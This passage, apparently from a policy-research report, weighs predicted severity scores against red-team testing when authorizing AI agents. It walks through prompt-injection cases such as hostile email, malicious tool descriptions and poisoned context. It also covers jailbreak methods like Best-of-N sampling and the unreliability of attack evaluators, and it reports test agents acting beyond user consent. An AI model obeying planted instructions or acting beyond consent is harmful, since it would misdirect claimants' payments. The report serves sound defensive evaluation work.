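| Asserted | Caseworkers catch nearly every wrong change, according to their manager | Not good enough for a decision |
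| Contradicted | It ignores instructions in attachments, although one test attachment worked | Redesign, reject or explicitly accept the risk |
| Unknown | The new model resists last year's attacks, but the vendor won't share its results | Treat the gap as a finding |

A predicted severity score can be graded "inferred" at best, because that grade covers expert judgement and evidence from analogous cases. The permissions behind the score may be documented, but the conclusion about hostile email still hasn't been tested.

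Janssen has not tried the grades on real decisions. He considers his full method too resource-intensive for routine automation, although labelling a single score would take an assessor a minute. His "tested" grade covers pilots, audits and independent reviews as well as operational tests, so the agency would have to add who attacked the assistant and how persistently. Otherwise, a replay of old attacks would get the same label as a month's work by skilled testers.

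Another labelling problem arises when testers find a weakness but stop before doing serious damage. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, deals with this by recording two severities. Potential severity is the full CVSS score. Demonstrated severity is the same score subject to a cap, which depends on how far the tester got:

demonstrated severity = the lower of the CVSS score and the cap

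The score cap is 6.9 if the tester reached the weakness but took no data, 8.9 if they read data, 9.4 if they changed data, and 10 if they ran code on the system or crossed into another system.

Suppose a weakness in how the assistant handles attachments has a potential severity of 9.1. A tester who gets the assistant to obey a harmless instruction has demonstrated a severity of 6.9 (Medium). If she then makes it change a bank account in a copy of the database, she has demonstrated the full 9.1 (Critical). An official who sees "6.9 demonstrated, 9.1 potential" knows which test to ask for next. For a system that nobody has attacked, the agency should leave the demonstrated severity blank, because a zero would look like a good result.

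The cap affects only weaknesses with a CVSS score above 6.9, so it would not affect the hostile-email weakness, which had a base score of 6.5 in the earlier calculation.

dos Santos has built the calculation into his own open-source tool, NeuroSploit. In an archived run against a practice website, the tool reported 27 findings and left the CVSS field empty in all of them, so he rates his own implementation of this feature as only partial.

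### Approval that narrows when evidence stops applying

A red-team report can be genuine but no longer describe the system in service. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes an authorization scheme that distinguishes between valid evidence, which is authentic and in date, and applicable evidence, which was gathered under conditions that still hold. An agent keeps a power only while evidence that is both valid and applicable supports it. The scheme withdraws powers when the evidence stops applying, and can restore them up to a ceiling that a responsible person has set in advance.

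If the vendor supplied a new model, the benefits agency's old hostile-email results would no longer apply, and a recomputed AIVSS score would not reflect the change. The assistant could immediately lose its permission to change bank accounts but keep filing documents while testers repeated the attacks. The official could write these rules into the terms and conditions of the authorization, accepting the risk at each level in advance.

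Shajari tested a prototype on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. While the market stayed within the conditions covered by an earlier evaluation, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When he switched the market to unfamiliar conditions, the prototype removed live trading, cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders for human approval. It restored the agent's permissions when the familiar conditions returned. Changing the dashboard's theme correctly had no effect.

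He also tested what happens to an action that the software approves just before the agent loses some of its powers. Each approval carries a version number, and the software rejected the outdated approval before it reached the broker. The benefits agency would need a similar check for a bank-account change already waiting in a queue.

How much to narrow the assistant's powers remains a policy choice. Given the same evidence, a cautious policy cut the trading limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The software also responds only to changes it can observe, and only if somebody has declared that the evidence depends on them. If the vendor updated the model without telling the agency, the software would still accept the old results as support for the assistant's powers.

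### When a test is worth its price

A calculation with invented inputs shows how a score can guide the decision to test. Suppose that 100 systems await authorization and one in five has a serious weakness. The score catches 80 per cent of these and clears 80 per cent of the sound systems. (Whether real scores are anywhere near this accurate is a separate question.)

| | Serious weakness | Sound | Total | Chance of a serious weakness |
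|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |
| Scored low | 4 | 64 | 68 | 5.9% |

Suppose also that a test costs $60,000 and finds 90 per cent of serious weaknesses, and that the agency fixes each one before it does harm. Testing the 32 high-scored systems costs $1.92 million and finds about 14 of their 16 weaknesses. Testing 32 systems picked at random from all 100 would cost the same and find about 6.

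Testing the other 68 systems costs $4.08 million and finds 3.6 weaknesses on average, or about $1.13 million for each one. So testing a low-scored system pays for itself only if a serious weakness would cause an avoidable loss of more than that. The general formula is

break-even loss = cost of test ÷ (chance of a serious weakness × share the test finds),

which gives 60,000 ÷ (0.0588 × 0.9) ≈ $1.13 million for a low-scored system and about $133,000 for a high-scored one.

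The break-even loss changes a great deal with the base rate, the share of all systems that have a serious weakness.

| Base rate | Chance of a serious weakness after a low score | Break-even loss, low score | Break-even loss, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | $5.13 million | $383,000 |
| 10% | 2.7% | $2.47 million | $217,000 |
| 20% | 5.9% | $1.13 million | $133,000 |
| 40% | 14.3% | $467,000 | $92,000 |
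| 80% | 50% | $133,000 | $71,000 |

If the worst mistake a system could make would cost the agency $50,000, skipping the $60,000 test is reasonable in every row, whatever the score. If the worst mistake would cost $1 million, the agency can reasonably skip the test for a low-scored system when the base rate is 20 per cent or less, but not when it is 40 per cent. If a leak of claimants' records would cost $10 million, the test is worth its cost even at a base rate of 5 per cent.

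The bank-account assistant has a high score, and in the worst version of the earlier example it diverted $450,000 a year. That is well above the $133,000 threshold, so the agency should test it. If it had scored low, one year's loss would not have justified the test, but the $1.35 million lost over a three-year authorization would have. The loss to compare with the threshold therefore depends on how long a weakness would go unnoticed. It should also include hardship to claimants, which is hard to express in dollars.

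The base rate is also hard to estimate, and it depends on what the agency counts as serious. In the Gray Swan contests, attackers broke every model at least once. If a single successful email attack counted as serious, almost every assistant that reads outside mail would have a serious weakness, and the score would do little to distinguish between them. The agency needs a definition tied to the amount of harm, such as an attack success rate that would cause more harm than it is prepared to accept.

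The 90 per cent detection rate is probably too high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. If the test found only 45 per cent of serious weaknesses, the break-even loss for a low-scored system would double to $2.27 million.

Because the 90 per cent test misses some weaknesses, an average of 1.6 of the 16 high-scored systems with a serious weakness would pass, along with the 16 sound ones. A high-scored system that has passed therefore still has a 9.1 per cent chance of a serious weakness, compared with 5.9 per cent for a low-scored system that nobody has tested. Janssen warns against reading his grades as probabilities, and here the system with the better grade carries the greater risk. So the official has good reason to keep considering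 the score after the test results arrive.

The formula can also help decide how deeply to test. Suppose an automated test costs $5,000 and finds half of the serious weaknesses. With the original base rate of 20 per cent, the best choice for each system would be as follows.

| Score | No test | Automated test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Loss below $170,000 | $170,000 to $2.34 million | Above $2.34 million |
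| High | Loss below $20,000 | $20,000 to $275,000 | Above $275,000 |

A cheap automated test gives the agency much less reason to leave a system untested. But the full test costs $55,000 more, which only the additional findings can justify, so its threshold for low-scored systems rises from $1.13 million to $2.34 million.

The reasoning above counts each system's loss separately. If one new technique could break dozens of similar assistants in the same week, the combined loss might justify a test that no single agency would pay for.

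### Random tests of low-scored systems

People who want red-team tests for every system can object that tiering hides the score's errors. If testers attack only the 32 high-scored systems, they will find about 14 weaknesses and may conclude that the score works well. They would get the same results whether the low-scored group contained 4 weak systems or 30. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies a similar problem in lending, where the lender sees outcomes only for the applications it accepts. The benefits agency might learn of a missed weakness from a theft, but a year without thefts could simply mean that no thief had tried.

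The usual reply is to test some low-scored systems anyway, chosen at random. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does something similar when it selects workplaces to inspect. OSHA (2025) keeps separate lists of workplaces with high and low injury rates, and the National Law Review reports that OSHA samples the low-rate list at random to check the accuracy of the data. Employers report those figures themselves, much as a system's owner supplies the facts behind an AIVSS score. OSHA also samples employers that failed to submit their figures, so employers can't be sure of avoiding inspection by not reporting.

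Random tests would discourage owners from describing their systems too favourably, for the same reason. An owner might avoid a mandatory test this way, but the system could still be selected for a random one.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine mandatory and random checks. The paper studies streams of AI decisions with confidence scores, but the method also applies to severity scores. The agency would test every system that scores above a cut-off and, say, one in ten of the rest, chosen at random. Each weakness found in a random test counts as ten, because on average nine similar systems go untested for each one selected.

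The agency then lowers the cut-off each time it finds a weakness in a low-scored system, so that more systems get a mandatory test, and raises it slightly each time it finds one in a high-scored system. If the agency wants no more than 10 per cent of serious weaknesses to escape testing, a weakness found in a random test moves the cut-off 80 times as far as one found in a mandatory test. In the example above, the random draw would miss an average of 3.6 of the 20 weak systems, or 18 per cent. That exceeds the 10 per cent limit, so the method would bring more systems into mandatory testing over time.

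The guarantee holds even if the score is inaccurate, which is useful when nobody knows how accurate it is. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on more than 8,000 chatbot responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The share of missed errors stayed close to the target, though it was slightly above it in some cases.

But they assume that the checker is always right, and red-team testers make mistakes. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With 20 weak systems and a one-in-ten draw, it would allow the share of weak systems that escape detection to differ from the target by more than 50 percentage points. A guarantee that loose is useless to a single agency, so agencies would have to pool their results.

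Random selection is also an inefficient way to learn about the worst cases. One experiment in *Hidden Tails* hid the outcomes of some loans and then revealed about 16 per cent of them. Choosing which to reveal with a targeting method removed 61 per cent of the estimated uncertainty about the largest losses, compared with 16 per cent for choosing at random. The benefits agency could therefore direct some extra tests at the low-scored systems that could do the most damage. It should probably keep assigning some tests at random, since targeted tests may miss the kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

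Testing one in ten of the 68 low-scored systems would take about seven tests and cost $420,000. By the earlier calculation, many of these tests would cost more than they save, but their main purpose is to check whether the scores work. The agency may not learn much from one round, because seven tests would find nothing about two-thirds of the time even if the scores were as accurate as assumed.

### How much delay would remain

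Supporters of full replacement have the opposite complaint, that tiering still causes long delays. Suppose each test occupies the agency's only team for six weeks. Testing all 100 systems would take about eleven and a half years, and testing only the 32 high-scored systems and seven of the others would take four and a half years. A program could score all 100 in an afternoon.

Tiering mainly helps the low-scored systems. If the agency is willing to run them untested for a while, it can approve them first and test a random sample later. Systems that need a full test gain little, except that the most dangerous ones are tested first. The agency could let a high-scored system start work with reduced powers while it waits for testers, as under the Restrict decision in *R-BED*.

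Carroll found that much of the delay in authorization comes from steps other than testing, and neither tiering nor full replacement would shorten those steps. A low-scored system would skip the test but still wait in the same queue for the official's attention.

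## Whether predicted scores match what attackers achieve

The tiering example assumed a score that catches 80 per cent of the systems with a serious weakness. To test whether a real score does that well, researchers would have to score deployed AI systems, have skilled testers attack the same systems, and compare the results. None of the five studies discussed here does this. One checks whether different people give the same AIVSS ratings, three check how well software predicts analysts' ratings of ordinary software flaws, and one compares predictions with analysts' ratings and with the cost of past incidents.

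So all five lack the comparison that matters most to an authorizing official. The easier comparisons are still useful, because a score that fails them is unlikely to pass the harder one. For example, if two assessors give the same assistant different scores, at least one score is wrong.

### Agreement between assessors

The most direct evidence on AIVSS comes from *Beyond the Mandate*, the security analysis of the Agent Payments Protocol. One person had scored the protocol's 48 threats, and the researchers tested whether others would put the threats in the same severity bands. After two practice examples, eight people from universities and companies each rated 15 threats. Everyone rated the same five, and each person's other ten came from one of two separate batches, for a total of 120 ratings of 25 threats. The raters chose values for the eleven CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and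 the researchers used these to calculate the scores and bands.

The result fell in the same band as the original rater's in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5 per cent). Eight people who carelessly called every threat Medium would have matched at most 88 ratings (73 per cent), because four of the five threats that everyone rated were High.

The researchers also measured how well the raters agreed with one another.

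| Statistic | Estimate | 95% interval | Corrects for chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs of raters | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 | No |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 | Yes |

Correcting for chance matters when most threats belong in one band. Suppose two raters each call 95 of 100 threats Medium and five High, and never call the same threat High. They agree on 90 of the threats, but their Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure of agreement, is slightly below zero.

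The researchers had set a target in advance of at least 0.61 for the lower end of the AC2 interval, and the result easily met it. But AC2 tends to be high when most ratings fall in one band, and the version they used gives partial credit for near misses. With four bands, the usual weights count a disagreement between Medium and High as eight-ninths of an agreement, even though it would change the decision of an official who approves Medium systems and refuses High ones. Krippendorff's alpha gives the same partial credit but tends to be lower when ratings are concentrated in one band, and its interval extends below 0.61. The raters probably did agree well, but 25 threats are too few to establish how well.

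The raters' task was also easier than scoring a system for authorization, because the researchers told them which deployment architecture to assume and fixed the threat multiplier at 0.97 and the mitigation factor at 1.00 for every threat. The raters therefore did not have to judge whether a safeguard worked. For the benefits assistant, that judgement alone lowered the score from 8.5 to 5.7.

Agreement on bands can also hide disagreement on the answers behind them. The study used version 0.5 of AIVSS, in which a threat with a score of 5.5 needs about three more points on the agent factors, out of a possible ten, to become High. Two raters could differ on several factors and still both arrive at Medium. (In fairness, the researchers deliberately included threats close to the High boundary, where small differences do change the band.)

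Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores were accurate, because all eight raters used the same rubric and read the same threat descriptions. An error in either would have biased all their scores in the same direction.

The researchers built a test system, since no complete public deployment of the protocol existed, and demonstrated all eight threats that scored High. These attacks may not provide the missing check on the scores' accuracy. In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant gets the agent to obtain authority to spend $80. The attack requires a weakened approval rule inside the agent, misleading catalogue terms, and a price tool that omits the payee's name.

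These demonstrations show that the High threats are real under the conditions the researchers set up. They don't show that High threats are easier to carry out or more harmful than the 40 threats with lower scores, because the researchers didn't set out to demonstrate those. If the lower-scored threats had worked just as well, the scores would not have helped tell the threats apart.

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68 per cent of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same flaws again. Participants made many of their errors on two of the more factual metrics, which record where an attacker has to be and what access rights the attacker needs.

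That 68 per cent is a share of people, not of ratings, so it doesn't directly contradict the 92.5 per cent for AIVSS. If each rating had a one in ten chance of changing, someone who repeated eleven ratings would have a 69 per cent chance of changing at least one. Still, a fixed cut-off for approval is a problem when an assessor can disagree with her own earlier rating. She might rate the assistant 6.8 in March and 7.1 in June, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

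### Predictions and analysts' ratings

Software that predicts CVSS ratings could help security teams decide which flaws to look at while they wait for official ratings. Analysts can't keep up with the number of new flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that the US National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 flaws in 2024, over 38 per cent more than the year before. By mid-2024, its staff had analysed fewer than a tenth of the 12,700 that had arrived since February.

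Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *VLAI*, trained a language model to sort flaws into four severity bands from their written descriptions. They held out 60,000 of about 610,000 descriptions for testing, and the model chose the right band for 82.8 per cent of them. They also tested it on recent flaws that had no official score yet, and about 85 per cent of its predictions matched the scores published later. Most errors were off by one band, often too high.

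The second test is better because the model couldn't have seen official scores that didn't yet exist. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy don't say how many flaws the test covered, so we can't tell how precise the 85 per cent is. They also don't report how often a simple guess, such as Medium every time, would have been right.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that a vendor could lower the predicted severity by leaving a phrase such as "remote code execution" out of the description. The benefits agency's system owner, who could already lower an AIVSS score with favourable answers, might do the same by writing "the assistant may misread some messages" instead of "an outsider can redirect benefit payments by email". Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recommend using their model to supplement expert analysis, not replace it.

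Jafarikhah and colleagues asked six general-purpose language models to predict the value of each of the eight metrics in CVSS version 3.1 for more than 31,000 flaws, based on their descriptions. They compared the predictions with a baseline that always guessed the most common value of each metric. They left out each flaw's identifier so that the models couldn't use it to recall the published rating, though a model may still have seen the same description next to its rating during training. The table gives results on six metrics for GPT-5, the best model overall.

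| Metric | Most common value every time | GPT-5 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.8 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 15.3 |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 22.1 |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 25.7 |
| Confidentiality impact | 45.4% | 76.1% | 30.7 |

GPT-5 was much better than the baseline at predicting what an attacker could read and whether a user has to act first. It was barely better on attack complexity, which records whether an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, and the other five models did worse than the baseline. So the models were weakest on one of the metrics that describe how hard an attack is, and that difficulty is a large part of what an authorizing official needs to know about hostile email.

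An error in attack complexity alone can change the severity band. For example, an attacker might be able to exploit a flaw over a network with no account and no help from a user, seriously damaging the integrity of data but doing no other harm. CVSS 3.1 gives that flaw 7.5 (High) if attack complexity is low and 5.9 (Medium) if it is high. For hostile email, the choice between low and high might depend on how often the attack succeeds, which a description doesn't give.

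Errors also add up across metrics. If GPT-5's errors on the six metrics were independent, it would get all six right for only about 28 per cent of flaws. The true figure is probably higher, since a badly written description is likely to cause several errors at once. A wrong metric value doesn't always change the severity band, which may partly explain why a model that predicts the band directly, like VLAI, can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

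Jafarikhah and colleagues found that combining several models' answers improved the results only marginally, and that the models tended to get the same flaws wrong. They attribute much of this shared error to descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out important context. Another model reading the same description can't supply the missing facts, so its agreement is weak confirmation, much like agreement among eight human raters using the same rubric.

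Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, gave language models short pieces of vulnerable C and C++ code, usually with up to three scored examples, and asked for a CVSS score. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and official scores, which makes large misses count disproportionately.

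The lowest mean squared error was 3.08, from GPT-4o mini with three examples. The official scores in that experiment had a standard deviation of 1.79, so always guessing the average score, without looking at the code, would have given an error of about 1.79² = 3.2. The model's error was about 4 per cent lower.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues were mainly interested in models that a company can run on its own computers, which would keep its code private. They conclude that CodeLlama2-7B, a small model of this kind, is a practical building block for rating severity. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the model's lowest error in the same set of experiments, 5.86, which is about twice what the constant guess would have given.

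GPT-4o mini's predictions may still have had some value despite their poor squared error. If they had varied as much as the official scores and correlated with them at about 0.5, the error would also have been about 3.1. Such predictions would be no use for deciding whether a flaw is a 6 or an 8, but they could help put a long list of flaws in rough order. The task was also very hard, since the code snippets had at most 300 characters and couldn't show how anyone would deploy the software.

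All of these studies treat the published CVSS rating as the right answer, though Jafarikhah and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings vary somewhat. Suppose analysts choose the correct severity band 80 per cent of the time and a model matches the analysts 85 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is correct only 68 to 71 per cent of the time. For an AI system, even a correct prediction would only give the band that a well-informed analyst would choose from a description, without showing what happens when somebody attacks the system.

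### Severity, exploitation and cost

Several other scores estimate how likely attackers are to use a flaw, which a CVSS base score leaves out. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. Its first version was a statistical model with 16 inputs, and its developers later switched to a machine-learning method that predicted better.

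EPSS predicts whether a software flaw will be exploited, so its developers can check it against what attackers later do. Severity is not an event that researchers can observe, so they compare severity predictions with other ratings. That makes EPSS a better model for a score that an authorizing official could use. But like the learned predictors, EPSS covers only catalogued software flaws. It also estimates the probability of exploitation anywhere, while the official has to decide about one system.

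Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues cite research showing that about half of real-world exploits occur before anyone publishes a CVSS score for the flaw. This favours prediction, because a rough score on the first day may be more useful than a careful one after the attack. But the same research found that analysts initially score and prioritise only a small fraction of exploited flaws correctly, so a model trained to match their ratings would reproduce some of their mistakes.

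The same paper compares CVSS with Cisco's Kenna Risk Score in a confidential set of more than 5,000 flaws. The Kenna data include information on malware, breaches and online discussion of each flaw. CVSS scores were closely related to Kenna's adjusted version of CVSS, but less closely to the risk score. This suggests that adding information about attackers changes the ranking. Kenna's score is also a prediction, however, so the comparison doesn't establish which score is closer to what attackers do.

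Of the five studies, only the one by Foundjem and colleagues, who built the graph neural network described earlier, compares a predicted severity score with recorded harm. They report rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists are in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The network's scores correlated at 0.63 with the CVSS base scores of 651 flaws and at 0.58 with the cost of 87 cases from the AI Incident Database. They take this as evidence that the network ranks threats in line with what people conclude after an incident.

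The first figure, 0.63, is weak evidence about real attacks. The network learns to predict a reweighted CVSS score, and its inputs include each flaw's CVSS vector, the list of metric values that determines the base score. A CVSS calculator given the same vector would reproduce the base score exactly, for a rank correlation of 1. The 0.63 therefore shows mainly that the network's scores are not just a copy of CVSS. Only outside evidence can show whether the differences make them better or worse.

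The comparison with incident costs could in principle supply that evidence, but it is hard to interpret. The network's graph contains flaws, products, online discussions, attack techniques and three kinds of cluster, but no incidents, so it isn't clear how the network predicted an incident's severity. Elsewhere in the paper, Foundjem and colleagues reduce their results from the AI Incident Database to 12 distinct attacks, so at least 75 of the 87 cases with a cost must come from outside that group.

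One of the supporting figures is also odd. The paper reports that a share of 0.78 of the ten cases with the highest predicted severity are also among the ten most costly, but a single comparison can give only a multiple of 0.1. The figure may be an average of several runs.

The 0.58 figure is a rough estimate. With 87 cases, sampling uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.71. The database also contains only reported incidents, so a score could rank them perfectly by cost and still be useless for predicting which systems will have an incident.

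The table shows what a correlation of 0.63 between predicted and true severity would mean for an agency. It assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

| Rank correlation with true severity | Most severe fifth that the score also puts in its top fifth | Most severe fifth that the score puts in its lower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | About 49% | About 16% |
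| 0.63 | About 53% | About 13% |
| 0.90 | About 76% | Under 1% |

In the tiering example, the 32 systems with the highest scores included 16 of the 20 with a serious weakness. If those 20 are the most severe fifth, a score with a rank correlation of 0.63 would place about 14 of them among the 32, leaving six among the low-scored systems instead of four. The loss at which testing a low-scored system pays off would then fall from $1.13 million to about $756,000.

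That result is tolerable for tiered testing, because a score of that quality would still find more than twice as many weak systems as choosing 32 at random. It is a bigger problem if the score replaces testing, because nobody would ever test the six. The calculation also favors the score by assuming a correlation of 0.63 with the true severity of weaknesses in deployed AI systems, which no study has yet shown.

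Foundjem and colleagues also tested their score for two weeks at a security operations centre with 16 analysts. The system sorted incoming alerts into high, medium and watch queues by predicted severity. Across 412 incidents, the average time before an analyst first acted fell from 37 minutes to 28, with no significant change in the rate of false alarms. This supports using a score to organise work. But analysts can also start sooner on the wrong incident, so the time saved doesn't measure the score's accuracy.

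### Reading and attacking the same system

None of these studies compared a deployed AI system's severity score with the results of testers attacking it, but one experiment in *Beyond the Mandate* comes fairly close. The researchers built a scanner that looks for weaknesses in payment agents in three ways. A fixed program checks the source code and configuration. A language model compares the specifications that different parts of the system use for the same transaction. An automated attacker, also built on a language model, runs prepared attacks against a test copy. The first two methods only read material about the system, as someone computing a predicted score would.

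The researchers ran each method five times on four versions of their own test system. The versions contained 18 known weaknesses in total, counting a weakness once for each version it appeared in. Half were of a type the researchers call semantic manipulation, in which an attacker influences what the agent reads or how it uses its tools, so that it does something the user didn't intend. Hostile email is one example. The table counts a weakness as found if one method reported it in all five runs.

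| Type of weakness | Total | Found by reading | Found only by attacking | Missed by every method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| All other types | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Reading did very well on the other types, which included one component accepting requests from the wrong role and data leaking between parties that share a server. These are design or configuration faults, which leave traces in the code or the specifications. Reading found fewer than half of the semantic manipulation weaknesses. The weakness that only the attacker found was an agent calling its tools before the user had consented.

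The four that every method missed mostly concern how a model behaves with particular inputs. In the first, a tool's description contains malicious instructions. In the second, outside text poisons the material the agent uses to prepare a payment. In the third, several agents take steps that are each acceptable but together go beyond what the user wanted. In the fourth, the agent follows its original instructions less and less over a long conversation.

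The automated attacker found only two of the 18 weaknesses in every run, and another two in some runs. A supporter of substitution could fairly point out that reading found 13. But this attacker ran fixed procedures, and only against weaknesses for which the researchers had written a procedure and a test of success. It resembles the weak, predictable tests that gave false reassurance about prompt-injection defences in the work of Nasr and colleagues, and its results are weak evidence of what skilled people who adapt their attacks would have found.

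The experiment also favored reading, because the researchers had catalogued the weaknesses before writing the checks and ran the experiment on a system they had built themselves. The scanner reports whether a weakness is present, not how severe it is, so the experiment doesn't test AIVSS or any other severity score. With only nine weaknesses of each type, the proportions are also imprecise.

Still, the difference between the two types is unsurprising, because files record the benefits assistant's permissions but not how it responds to a cleverly worded email.

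## How far red-team results can be trusted

A red-team test shows how the assistant responds to a cleverly worded email. But the attack success rate the testers report also depends on how they defined success and how many times they tried. If those choices can change the rate a lot, someone who wants to replace testing with predicted scores can fairly ask why an authorizing official should prefer the measured rate to a predicted score.

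### Deciding whether an attack worked

Testers who send thousands of attacks rarely read every reply. They usually rely on an evaluator, a program that labels each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. Some evaluators check for fixed patterns, such as a phrase common in refusals. Others are language models with written instructions on what counts as success.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how results change when only the evaluator changes. They used Garak, a popular open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a language model, to collect about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 categories of attack. They then labelled each reply twice, once with Garak's own evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, and once with a language model, Grok-4.1.

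The two sets of labels differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. In the worst category they differed on 97 per cent. These figures don't show how much the success rates differed, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If one evaluator counts 50 replies as successes and another counts a different 50, the success rate is the same.

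To find out which labels were better, the researchers had a third language model, GPT-5.2, independently check the replies in the 22 categories. It agreed with 72 per cent of the labels from Garak's evaluators and 89 per cent of those from Grok-4.1, but the gap varied greatly between categories.

| Attack category | Garak's evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
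| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Instructions hidden in a longer text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Reciting training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Hidden instructions are the closest match to hostile email, and there the choice of evaluator made little difference.

Erez and colleagues propose a correction based on this pattern. A tester labels the same replies with two evaluators and flags the categories where they disagree on more than 5 per cent of replies. She then runs the verifier on those categories and, in each one, keeps the evaluator that matches it more often. Replacing Garak's evaluators in 17 categories gave the highest overall accuracy, 89.9 per cent, slightly better than replacing them in all 22. Full replacement added only $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

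The researchers also put a range around each success rate by adding and subtracting the rate at which the evaluator disagreed with the verifier. The reported ranges reach ±33 percentage points, although the researchers' accuracy table implies about ±40 for one category. These are worst-case ranges, since the success rate would be off by that much only if every error went in the same direction. The verifier also makes mistakes. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93 per cent of them.

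*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses far more human labels and reports a worse result. People labelled 6,642 replies that one evaluator had marked as harmful, and agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Their standard wasn't strict, because they counted any real attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Four other evaluators averaged 53 or 57 per cent accuracy on these replies (the paper gives both figures), which is little better than chance.

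The selection makes evaluators look worse than they would in an ordinary test, because it leaves out every reply that the first evaluator marked as safe, and most of those are plain refusals that are easy to label. For the same reason, the study can't show how many successful attacks evaluators miss. But the false alarms changed a ranking. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. With so many tries, an attack is likely to produce some harmless reply that the evaluator wrongly flags.

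Adding more evaluators doesn't reliably correct errors, because evaluators can share the same ones. On some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

The benefits agency can avoid much of this trouble. To learn whether a hostile email worked, its testers can check the copy of the database for a changed bank account instead of interpreting a reply. They would still need an evaluator for vaguer failures, such as a reply that reveals too much about somebody's case.

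False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the relation between the true rate and the rate that testers should expect to report:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 1.5 per cent of attacks really succeed, and that the evaluator catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly counts 5 per cent of failed attacks as successes. The reported rate is then 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.05 × 0.985, or about 6.3 per cent, which is about four times the true rate. A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards to 1.5 per cent, but she has to know them precisely. If she thought the false-alarm rate was 6 per cent instead of 5, she would arrive at 0.3 per cent.

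Many researchers don't report how reliable their labels are. Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents in *Measurement Without Validity* and found that 26 gave no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He and three language models coded the papers independently and agreed well on whether each paper gave one, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834. They agreed much less on his broader finding that about 80 per cent of the papers used a wrong or incomplete statistic or none at all, and their estimates ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so neither figure estimates the rate across the whole field.

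Several of the 26 papers score agents with a fixed rule, such as a database check, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. Omitting an agreement statistic is therefore a less serious flaw in these papers than it would be if a language model judged the results. Fixed rules can still be badly wrong. Caban cites a benchmark in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks.

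### Comparing two success rates

An official may want to compare the attack success rates of two vendors' assistants, or of this year's model and last year's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for this. The rates must estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

One of its examples compares two ways of getting a model to answer harmful requests. The first method's inventors reported a success rate of 89 per cent for it and 31 per cent for the second. But they drew 392 replies to each request with the first method and scored the one that looked most harmful, while they drew only one reply with the second. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98). The comparison therefore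 fails the first condition, and a better evaluator would not fix it.

The researchers then tested how often repeating a request was enough to succeed. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in an earlier study, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that made the replies highly random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attack methods in the earlier study achieved 88 per cent, though with a slightly different evaluator.

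Red-team reports can mislead an official because the same result can be reported as very different percentages. One vendor might report that 0.5 per cent of hostile emails worked, and another that an attack succeeded in 22 per cent of its scenarios within 50 emails. These figures are equivalent if each email has the same independent chance of working.

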